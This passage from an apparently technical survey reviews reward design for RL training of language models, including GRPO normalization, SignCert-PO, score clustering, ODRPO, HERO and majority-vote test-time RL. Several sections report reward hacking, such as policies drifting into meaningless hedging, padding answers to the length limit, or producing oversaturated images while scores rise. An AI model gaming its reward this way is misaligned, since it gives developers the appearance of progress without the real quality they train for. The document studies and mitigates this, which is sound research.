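$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

For a positive advantage, clipping the probability ratio removes the incentive to raise it above $1+\epsilon$. This slows exploitation but doesn't change which responses earn reward. If each update made an exploit 20% more likely, it would still go from one response in 10,000 to about one in ten after 38 updates.

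### How GRPO can undo the protection

PAR makes reward differences near the ceiling tiny, but GRPO makes them large again by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table compares two groups of four responses, one spread around the reference and the other close to the ceiling.

| Lead over reference | PAR reward | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
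| −1 | 0.269 | −0.326 | −1.41 |
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.095 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.731 | +0.136 | +0.59 |
| 2 | 0.881 | +0.286 | +1.23 |
| | | | |
| 6.0 | 0.9975 | −0.00033 | −1.39 |
| 6.1 | 0.9978 | −0.00010 | −0.40 |
| 6.2 | 0.9980 | +0.00012 | +0.49 |
| 6.3 | 0.9982 | +0.00031 | +1.30 |

The rewards in the second group are about a thousand times closer together, yet the advantages are almost the same. A hard ceiling avoids this if all four responses exceed it, because their rewards are then identical and their advantages zero. But if three reach a ceiling of 4 and the fourth scores 3.99, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it had scored −100.

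An experiment by Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how serious this can be. Language-model agents carried out household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. They received 10 points for success, plus a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Over a whole attempt the bonus could change the total by at most $\lambda = 0.1$. In groups where every attempt failed, however, the bonus could supply most of the remaining variation. If $s_i$ is the bonus of attempt $i$ before multiplication by $\lambda$, with group mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$, the advantage is then approximately

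$$A_i \approx \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

The factor $\lambda$ cancels, so making the bonus smaller doesn't help. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 each time. The usual limit for small groups didn't apply because the software compared up to 200 individual steps at once. The agents learned to predict their surroundings perfectly, but in each case they ended up completing at most 1% of tasks. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, the success rate returned to that of agents trained without the bonus.

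Wang presents this as a limit on Fu and colleagues' first principle, since bounding the reward doesn't bound its influence after normalization. The bonus was added to the task reward and wasn't a clipped preference score, but the same algebra applies to both. Fu and colleagues' own GRPO runs were mostly stable, so the problem may depend on how often the differences within a group are nearly all trivial.

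Image generators trained with ordinary reward models have the same problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that these reward models often give similar images nearly identical scores, and that GRPO then magnifies the small differences between those scores. Training with one reward model produced oversaturated colours, and training with another produced unnaturally dark pictures, while the scores kept rising. They argue that clipping the advantages afterwards would only make the updates smaller, because the updates would still push the model towards the same flaws.

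Their solution is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This improved the overall score on their benchmark by 5.84 points. But win rates still magnify small differences between images. If the comparisons rank four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 however similar the images are, and the best one gets an advantage of +1.34, so the benefit has to come from more reliable comparisons.

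Leaving out the division is simpler. In the table above, the advantages would then be the values in the third column, and the group near the ceiling would have almost no effect on training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that this improved the quality and variety of responses when the rewards came from a noisy Bradley–Terry model. It made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

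### Checking the sign of the advantage

A limit on rewards affects two responses with the same score equally, even if one score is much more reliable than the other. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to distinguish reliable scores from unreliable ones by checking how easily a small change to the reward model would reverse the sign of the advantage, and therefore the direction of the update.

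Most reward models first turn a response into a long list of numbers, its features $h$, and then compute the score as a weighted sum with weights $w$. If the advantage is the score minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation, then

$$A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar{h})$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights by a distance $\delta$ can change this advantage by at most $\delta\,\lVert h_j - \bar{h}\rVert$. The smallest change that could flip the sign is therefore

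$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of +0.6, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average, giving $\Delta_j$ values of 0.3 and 0.06. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first keeps two-thirds of its advantage (+0.4), while the second drops to −0.4, so training makes that response less likely.

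Unlike clipping, thresholds and ranks, SignCert-PO can put a higher-scoring response below a lower-scoring one. It can do this because it uses the features, which the reward model discards when it reduces a response to a single score. These reversals can be frequent, since the developers set $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of responses in each batch gets a negative multiplier. In one set of experiments, that share was 40%.

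Ono and colleagues measured true quality with a stronger reward model that was not used in the reinforcement learning. The table shows each policy's win rate against human-written reference responses, based on that model's scores. The baseline is Dr. GRPO, the version of GRPO without the division.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
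| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |

The method helped most when ordinary training went badly, and made little difference otherwise. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by win rate under the stronger model, which a developer without such a model couldn't do.

A sign can also be stable but wrong, for example when a reward model has learned to favour long answers. Small changes to its weights may leave that preference intact, and the method will treat the resulting advantages as reliable. Ono and colleagues also note that a large error on one response can shift the group mean and flip the signs of the others, as the exploit scoring 11.0 did to the honest responses in the earlier example. The method doesn't replace the KL penalty either. When they reduced its coefficient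 from 0.01 to 0.001, true quality collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO.

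## Is a reward with a few levels harder to exploit than a continuous score?

GRPO magnifies small differences between scores because it divides by their spread, but it can't separate scores that are equal. A continuous reward model almost never gives two responses the same score. A reward with a few levels often does, and training then doesn't favour either one. This helps when the responses are equally good, but it loses useful information when one is better.

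### Differences that mean nothing

Viswanathan and colleagues call a reward model oversensitive when it gives different scores to equally good responses. Most benchmarks miss this problem because they are built on the assumption that one response is always better than the others. The best reward models agree with annotators 94% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, and 84% on its successor, but we can learn little from these figures about how the models score equally good responses.

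The paper therefore measures two things separately. Let $u$ be a response's true quality, which takes whole-number levels, let $r$ be its score, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance within which two scores count as equal. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response gets a clearly higher score, and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get roughly equal scores:

$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

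$$\mathrm{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

In the Wimbledon example, six answers were right and two were wrong. When scores within 3 points count as equal, the reward model Skywork V1 put the right answer ahead in 83% of the right–wrong pairs, but scored only 25% of the equally good pairs as equal.

The main theorem assumes that each score is a straight-line function of quality plus an error:

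$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < \frac{s}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the gap between the average scores of neighbouring quality levels. Since every error is smaller than half that gap, scores from different levels never overlap. Suppose bad responses average 0 and good ones average 10, with errors of less than 5 either way. Two good responses might then score 6 and 14, and training on the raw scores would strongly reinforce whatever made the second one score higher. A threshold at 5 gives both the same reward and still rejects every bad response.

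If the errors are spread evenly over the allowed range, the two measures for raw scores are $D = 1 - \epsilon^2/2$ and $\mathrm{Spec} = \epsilon(2-\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is in units of the gap.

| Reward | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no tolerance | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Raw score, tolerance of 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| Raw score, best tolerance (2/3) | 78% | 89% | 83% |
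| Threshold halfway between the levels | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The result depends on where the threshold is set. If it were set at 10, the average score of the good responses, half of them would fail, and two good responses would get different rewards half the time.

The assumption about errors is also strong. Viswanathan and colleagues relax it by letting the errors follow a Gaussian distribution. If their standard deviation is half the gap, raw scores rank a good response above a bad one 92% of the time and reverse the order 8% of the time. A halfway threshold reverses only 2.5% of pairs, less than a third as many, but it ranks just 71% correctly and ties the rest. The paper proves that the threshold still does better on the average of the two measures at every tolerance below one gap, but a developer who needs fine rankings might not weight them equally.

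The theorem covers a small bias towards some feature, such as a turn of phrase, that the model could learn to produce more easily than better answers. Neither version covers a response whose score is very wrong, such as the exploit that scored 11.0 in the earlier example.

### Grouping scores by their uncertainty

Developers don't know the quality levels in advance, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them for each group of responses. They use Monte Carlo dropout, which means running the reward model several times while randomly switching off a small part of the network. They make four passes and switch off 2% each time. The variation among the four scores gives a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for each response. The method then treats scores as Gaussian and calculates the probability that two responses differ by less than a chosen amount $\Delta$:

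$$P(\text{gap} < \Delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - g}{v}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - g}{v}\right)$$

where $g$ is the difference between the two estimated scores and $v^2$ is the sum of their two variances, $\hat\sigma_i^2$ and $\hat\sigma_j^2$. A clustering algorithm merges responses as long as every pair in a cluster has a probability above $p^*$. The lowest cluster gets the lowest whole number as its reward, the next cluster gets the next number, and so on.

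For Skywork V1, the paper uses $\Delta = 10$ and a probability threshold of $p^* = 0.8$. If two scores each have a standard deviation of 3 and are 4 apart, the probability that they differ by less than $\Delta$ is 92%, so the responses can share a cluster. A gap of 7 lowers the probability to 76%, so they can't. With standard deviations of 1, the same gap of 7 gives 98%, so they can. Oddly, the rule merges responses less readily when the reward model's scores are less certain, and it never merges responses whose scores are more than $\Delta$ apart. Making 3, 8 or 12 dropout passes instead of 4 barely changed the results, so the choice of $\Delta$ may matter more than the dropout.

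Clustering can't correct a wrong order. In the Wimbledon example, the two men's doubles champions scored −15.4 and −19.3 (Robert Farah), and the two wrong answers scored −18.8 (Jack Sock) and −21.9. Unless dropout moved these scores a great deal, all four would share a cluster. Training would then treat Sock and Farah equally, when it should favour Farah.

The benchmark test used a part of RewardBench 2 in which prompts can have several acceptable answers and have at least three unacceptable ones. The table compares raw scores, a threshold at each prompt's median score, and clustering. Two scores counted as equal if they differed by less than 10% of the spread of scores for that prompt. Each cell gives discriminative ability, then specificity, in per cent.

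| Reward model | Raw score | Median threshold | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 67.6 / 60.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 67.3 / 60.1 | 96.0 / 50.4 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 66.5 / 59.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 65.7 / 58.7 | 85.4 / 56.0 |

The median threshold does badly because it passes half the responses regardless of how many are acceptable. If two out of eight are acceptable, two unacceptable ones pass too. Clustering sets the number of levels based on the scores. Clipping the extreme 20% of scores hardly helped Skywork V1, raising its specificity only to 44.2.

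The gains from clustering are less certain than they appear in the table. An appendix gives Skywork V1 a specificity of 43.6 at the same default setting, rather than 52.5. With the lower figure, the average of the two measures would be almost the same as for raw scores. Clustering also reduced accuracy on the benchmark's own measure, from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. That measure requires every acceptable answer to score higher than every unacceptable one, so a single tie between a good answer and a bad one fails the prompt. Whether such ties do more harm than oversensitivity depends on how each affects training.

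### Teaching a model to hedge

Viswanathan and colleagues built reward models with a known flaw and trained against them. The main goal was to follow precise instructions, such as a required format, which a program can check. The spurious goal was to use hedging words like "possibly" and avoid words like "absolutely". Most of the preference pairs contained one correct and one incorrect response in the same style. The other, spurious pairs contained two equally correct or equally incorrect responses, with the hedging one labeled as preferred. They trained one reward model on data with 10% spurious pairs and another on data with 20%.

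Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse. When 20% of the pairs were spurious, hedging came to dominate the responses. One policy's answer to a riddle went from "a casino" with a few qualifications to sentences so full of "possibly" that they no longer made sense. When 10% were spurious, correctness also declined, but without such obvious exploitation.

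Clipping worked well at 10% but very badly at 20%. The paper suggests that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping may sacrifice the main goal instead of containing the exploit. For instance, if hedging alone can raise a wrong answer's score to the limit, clipping gives that answer the same reward as a correct one. Clustering allowed a little more hedging but kept correctness high in both settings. Hedging was designed to affect the score less than correctness did, which is the situation the theorem describes, so the experiment doesn't test a flaw that outweighs real quality.

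Viswanathan and colleagues next used the four public reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO under two strengths of KL penalty. They tested it on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered rewards. Each comparison used three training runs. They counted a difference as real if the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages didn't overlap. By that rule, clustering was better in 10 comparisons and worse in none.

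The table gives the scores on MATH, the harder set of problems, under the stronger KL penalty. The model scored 47.2 before this training.

| Reward model | Raw score | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 51.9 ± 0.3 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork V2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 33.4 ± 28.3 |
| GRM | 48.5 ± 0.3 | 49.0 ± 0.5 |
| ArmoRM | 20.8 ± 16.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 |

The largest gain, with ArmoRM, came from avoiding a collapse, and the clustered model still finished slightly below where it had started. The 18-point drop with Skywork V2 doesn't count as a loss under the paper's rule, because the average includes one failed run in which the model answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question. Some raw-score runs failed in the same way. Ten gains and no clear losses are good evidence that clustering is often safer, but three runs each are too few to show that it is "never worse". All the experiments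 used one starting model and one training algorithm. Clustering made training about 15% slower.

### Ten yes-or-no questions

A judge that scores from 1 to 10 already produces a limited number of levels, but one mistaken score can still distort a whole group. Suppose eight responses receive 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7 and a mistaken 1. The 1 raises the standard deviation to 1.90, so GRPO's advantages for a 7 and a 6 differ by only 0.53, compared with 2.02 without that score.

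ODRPO, the method of Patel and colleagues, limits this damage by treating the score as ten yes-or-no questions of the form "is it at least $k$?" and normalizing the answers to each question separately:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu^{(k)}}{\sigma^{(k)}}, \qquad r_i^{(k)} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i \ge k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mu^{(k)}$ and $\sigma^{(k)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers at level $k$. At level 7, four responses pass and four fail, so the passes get +1 and the failures get −1. That gap of 2 would be almost the same without the mistaken score, and it wouldn't change if the 1 had been a 3. Levels that every response passes or every response fails contribute nothing.

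| Score | GRPO advantage | ODRPO, levels 2 to 6 | ODRPO, level 7 | ODRPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.59 | +1.89 | +1 | +2.89 |
| 6 | +0.07 | +1.89 | −1 | +0.89 |
| 1 (mistaken) | −2.57 | −13.23 | −1 | −14.23 |

The last row shows that the protection covers only the other seven responses. The misjudged response fails five levels that all the others pass, and each failure adds −2.65, so training pushes it down much harder than GRPO would.

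Weights can reduce this problem. One scheme multiplies each level's advantage by

$$w^{(k)} = \sqrt{k}\,\big(0.1 + 4\mu^{(k)}(1-\mu^{(k)})\big)$$

which favours levels that about half the responses pass. In the example, the gap between the 1 and a 6 is 5 times the gap between a 6 and a 7 under GRPO, 7.6 times under unweighted ODRPO, and 2.7 times with these weights. A second scheme, Gini-Median weighting, also reduces the weight of levels below the group's median.

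In the experiments, Patel and colleagues also normalized the summed advantages across each batch of 64 prompts, which partly restores the influence of outliers. If every other group in the batch were split evenly between 6 and 7, the one mistake above would shrink all the gaps by about 17% under unweighted ODRPO. That is a much smaller loss than under GRPO, but a noisy judge makes many such mistakes. The judge in these experiments sometimes gave the same response a 2 on one pass and a 10 on another.

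There is also a theoretical argument for ODRPO. With three or more score levels, GRPO's average update isn't the gradient of any fixed objective, so training doesn't steadily increase any single quantity. ODRPO does have a fixed objective, which in the limit of large groups is a sum of terms proportional to $\arcsin\sqrt{P_k}$, where $P_k$ is the probability of scoring at least $k$. The batch normalization and the Gini-Median weights used in the experiments both break this guarantee.

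Across two small Qwen models and two base algorithms, the weighted versions raised the average score on three benchmarks by a modest 1.2% to 3.3% in relative terms. The 14.8% improvement in the abstract is the largest gain on a single benchmark, a test of whether answers stick to a supplied document, where the score rose from 0.142 to 0.163. Some instruction-following scores fell. The results table doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

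More impressively, ODRPO with one score per response beat an algorithm that used 16. MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation, reached a win rate of 54.6% when the judge scored every response 16 times and training used the most common score. ODRPO reached 57.2% with one score per response and 59.8% with 32. Majority voting and ODRPO seem to reduce different parts of the damage from a noisy judge, since using both worked better than using either alone. A Qwen model supplied the training scores and Gemini decided the win rates, so the gains are less likely to have come from learning one judge's quirks.

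Neither method corrects a shared error. If the judge gives long answers an extra point, a long answer that deserves a 6 gets a 7 and passes the level-7 question every time.

### Better than a reference, or not

A more drastic way to coarsen a reward is to score only whether a response beats a fixed alternative. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tried this while training an AI companion to respond with empathy. Its scalar reward model, a fine-tuned version of WorldPM-72B, picked the preferred response in 98% of test pairs, but during training the policy soon learned that longer answers scored higher, and its responses grew until they hit the length limit.

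They compared three rewards from this model:

- With the raw score, reward hacking began after about 3,000 training samples.
- With the probability that the response was better than a reference answer, it began after about 4,000.
- With that probability reduced to yes or no, it began later than with the continuous probability, although the paper doesn't give a figure for the delay.

The binary reward delayed the exploit but didn't remove it. Its fixed cut-off at 50% changes what training rewards. A response with a 51% chance of beating the reference earns as much as one with a 99% chance, so making an answer longer earns nothing extra once its chance exceeds 50%. The cut-off removes the incentive to add length at once, whereas smooth saturation weakens it gradually. Fu and colleagues found that replacing such a probability with a random yes or no only adds noise, but that replacement keeps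 the average reward the same, and a fixed cut-off doesn't.

A binary reward can still be easy to exploit if the judgement behind it is shallow. The same project trained a judge to decide whether a sentence came from a person or a machine. One version was given only the reply, without the conversation, and was right about 91% of the time. Training on its yes-or-no verdicts led to severe reward hacking, with fluent replies that ignored the logic of the conversation.

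### When every response gets the same reward

The argument against coarsening starts with the same ties. When all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO learns nothing from that group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that, with a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns most from a group of eight when four pass.

When a model passes a prompt less than about 8% of the time, more than half of its groups of eight give no learning signal. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups gave no signal at the worst point of training. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a run on a task beyond the model's ability, in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. As a model improves, the prompts it always passes also stop giving a signal.

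Safety training is prone to silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward and GRPO has no signal to learn from. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used a system prompt that made the model likely to refuse harmful requests, so all eight responses to such a request could be clean refusals with a reward of 1. A group is also silent if all eight responses are unsafe, which is when the model most needs correction. GRPO showed no learning with 30 prompts but learned with 1,000. Silent groups would explain this, but the paper didn't count them.

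Silent groups don't always mean that training has failed. Verma nearly stopped a run on competition mathematics because 70% of its steps showed no reward and no loss, but the model was learning steadily from the rest. Developers can also keep the binary reward and change the data. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including DAPO and GRESO. DAPO resamples until groups contain both passes and failures, though this can't do much for a prompt that the model never solves. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them.

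A graded reward can use those prompts, because one failed attempt may be closer to a solution than another. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combine the two kinds of signal in a method called HERO. An answer checker first sorts responses into passes and failures. A reward model then ranks the responses within each set, and HERO rescales its scores to fit a narrow band:

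$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, z & \text{if the answer fails} \\ (1-\beta) + 2\beta\, z & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

where $z$ runs from 0 for the lowest score in the set to almost 1 for the highest. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, failures earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and passes between 0.9 and 1.1. The reward model can't lift a failure above a pass, but it can separate eight failures.

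On mathematics problems with answers that are hard to check automatically, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.3 with HERO, 57.1 with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. Blending the two signals without the bands made training unstable, so the benefit came from both keeping the reward model's detailed scores and confining them to the bands.

A threshold on the reward model wouldn't have adequately replaced the checker. On 250 hard-to-check problems, a threshold of 1 accepted 92% of correct answers but also 46% of wrong ones. A threshold of 7 accepted 62% of correct answers and 18% of wrong ones. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of correct answers and no wrong ones.

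HERO's bands offer less protection when a whole group fails. If the training algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, the factor $\alpha$ cancels, as the bonus size did in Wang's household-task experiment. The reward model then determines the full update for that group, however narrow the band is.

### Finding out which case applies

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Viswanathan and colleagues accept that differences in score help when they reflect differences in quality, and that coarser rewards might slow learning and lower a model's peak ability. The remaining disagreement is over whether score differences within a level reflect quality, which a developer can measure.

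The first thing to measure is how often coarsening leaves nothing to learn from. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a suitable quantity, the share of prompts on which a reward $R$ varies within the group:

$$\eta_R = P_q\big[\sigma_R^2(q) > 0\big]$$

Suppose a model fully solves a hard prompt 2% of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight responses fail in 85% of groups of eight, so those groups give no signal. If a judge instead uses five levels, and 40%, 30%, 20%, 8% and 2% of responses fall into them, all eight responses land on the same level in fewer than one group in 1,000. A few levels are therefore enough to give a signal in almost every group, and a continuous score would add almost no more groups with a signal.

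The second is whether the restored signal is right. In the 85% of groups where every attempt fails, the five-level reward trains the model entirely on the judge's ordering of failures. A developer can test that ordering by taking pairs of failed attempts, having experts or a stronger checker decide which is closer to a solution, and measuring how often the judge agrees. If it agrees 80% of the time, the extra levels reward partial progress, but if it agrees only half the time, they add noise, which may average out over many prompts. The worst case is a judge that consistently ranks the longer failure higher, because the extra levels would then train the model to write longer attempts in groups that otherwise would have had no effect on it.

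The same check is worth making among responses that pass, where the result may well be different. One failed proof can get much further than another, but correct answers to "name a winner at Wimbledon" differ only in style. A reward model that is useful for ranking failures could therefore be oversensitive to differences among successes. In that case, the developer should keep several reward levels below the pass mark and only one above it.

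## Can a model's own majority vote replace an answer key?

An answer checker needs correct answers to check against, and for many questions nobody has them. Test-time reinforcement learning uses the model's own most common answer instead. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the method, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
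3. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the responses.

This is like a majority vote among human annotators, except that all the votes come from one model, and each result is used to update that model. It is called "test-time" because the model was trained on the test questions, without their answers.

The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition exam, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

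A model trained with its own majority votes as labels can become more accurate than the original votes. On MATH-500, the original vote among 64 answers was right 66.4% of the time, while single answers after training were right 83.4% of the time. A vote can't contain more information about correctness than the answers it summarises, so one might have expected training to raise single answers only to the accuracy of the original vote.

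Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong label can still produce right rewards, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the first votes found the correct answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the responses got the reward that an answer key would have given them. The wrong answers were so scattered that most didn't match the wrong label either, so they correctly got a reward of 0.

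The 92% reward accuracy doesn't show that the rewards help the model learn. Suppose 10 of 64 responses give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one, and the other 49 are scattered. The vote gives 77% of the responses the correct reward, but GRPO's advantages are +2.32 for the most common wrong answer and −0.43 for everything else, including the right answer. Giving every response a reward of 0 would be 92% accurate in this example and teach the model nothing. Lucky hits therefore can't explain how a model learns from questions on which the vote is wrong.

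### Errors that cancel across a batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the puzzle by looking at many prompts together. For each prompt, training computes a gradient, which is a direction in which to change the model's parameters. It then adds up the batch's gradients and makes one update. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt, and the other prompts' gradients accounted for the rest.

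A wrong label therefore barely affects its own prompt. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 of the prompts that had both right and wrong answers. The vote-based update would still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76. The harm to training depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

Wilson and colleagues split the update from votes into a part along the update that an answer key would have produced and a part perpendicular to it:

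$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\kappa)\,G_{\text{key}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\kappa$ is the shrinkage, and it acts much like a lower learning rate. The perpendicular part $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which changes what the model learns.

Whether the misdirection matters depends on how vectors add. If $B$ vectors have typical length $s$ and an average cosine of $\rho$ between pairs, the squared length of their sum is

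$$B s^2\,\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big)$$

When the vectors have nothing in common, $\rho$ is 0 and the sum grows only as $\sqrt{B}$. When they share a direction, it eventually grows in proportion to $B$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of prompts with a wrong majority, and let the subscripts $e$ and $g$ refer to the errors and to the gradients from an answer key. The length of the misdirection relative to the answer-key update is then $R$, where

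$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

The table shows how far the update turns away from the right direction if half the labels are wrong. It assumes no shrinkage, errors as long as the gradients, and $\rho_g = 0.02$, which is close to the value Wilson and colleagues measured.

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
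|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32° | 34° |
| 256 | 16° | 28° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 27° |

A larger batch averages out unrelated errors, however many labels are wrong, but barely reduces shared ones. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors from majority votes had an average cosine similarity of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward. On prompts where the majority was right, the answer-key gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.022.

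The result is exact for random mistakes. Suppose each reward flips between 0 and 1 with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. A correct response then earns $1-\varepsilon$ on average and a wrong one earns $\varepsilon$, so the expected reward is

$$E[\tilde r] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $\varepsilon$, which leaves $1-2\varepsilon$ times the original update. With 30% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as long but points the same way. At 50%, it is zero. The flips also add noise, so training needs more prompts to estimate the direction with the same precision.

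### What the gradients showed

To test the theory, Wilson and colleagues recorded a compressed version of each response's gradient. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses.

A cosine of 1 is too strict a standard for comparing updates from different prompts, because much of each gradient is specific to its prompt. Even two updates based on the answer key, calculated from separate halves of the prompts, had cosines of only 0.37 to 0.84. They therefore corrected for this scatter with

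$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

where $X$ is the cosine between a vote update on one half and an answer-key update on the other, $Y$ is the cosine between two answer-key updates and $Z$ is the cosine between two vote updates. The result estimates how closely the two kinds of update would agree with unlimited prompts. Sampling error can push it slightly above 1.

| Model | Key against key | Vote against key | $c_\infty$ (95% interval) |
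|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

As far as the data can show, the two updates point in the same direction on average, but the intervals for the Llama models are too wide to rule out a modest difference.

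Wilson and colleagues then corrupted correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They flipped some at random and about as many by a shared rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | $c_\infty$, random flips | $c_\infty$, shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 30%, the shared rule turned the update slightly against the right direction, while random flips did not measurably damage it. A learned reward model scored 0.982, with an interval that excluded 1, because it favours certain kinds of response on every prompt. This error is small for one update (about 11°), but it would keep pushing in the same direction with further training.

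These comparisons leave out prompts on which every answer was wrong, because an answer key gives no update there. Majority voting still gives one, since it rewards the most common wrong answer. When Wilson and colleagues included all 256 prompts for Qwen3-4B-Base instead of only the 164 with mixed results, $c_\infty$ stayed near 1 (0.985). However, the misdirection in that batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the length of the answer-key update, so the vote and the answer key agree least on the hardest prompts.

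Full training runs with wrong labels give the theory some support. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, 2026) replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Corrupting up to 30% of the answers made little difference in most settings. Qwen models tolerated 70% corruption in mathematics and science, but Llama models got worse at 50% and above.

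### Training on true answers still ended ahead

The equivalence holds for one update at a time. Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same prompts, once with majority votes and once with true answers, and tested both models on MATH-500 after 20 steps. Training with votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the 26.2-point gain from true answers. But the accuracy of the majority vote among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points after training with votes, compared with 9.9 after training with true answers.

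Doubling the batch at step 10 didn't close the gap, so something other than misdirection within each batch must cause it. One possible cause is a weak similarity between the errors at different steps. Their average cosine was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the answer-key gradients. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than chance would predict, and the runs lasted only 26 steps.

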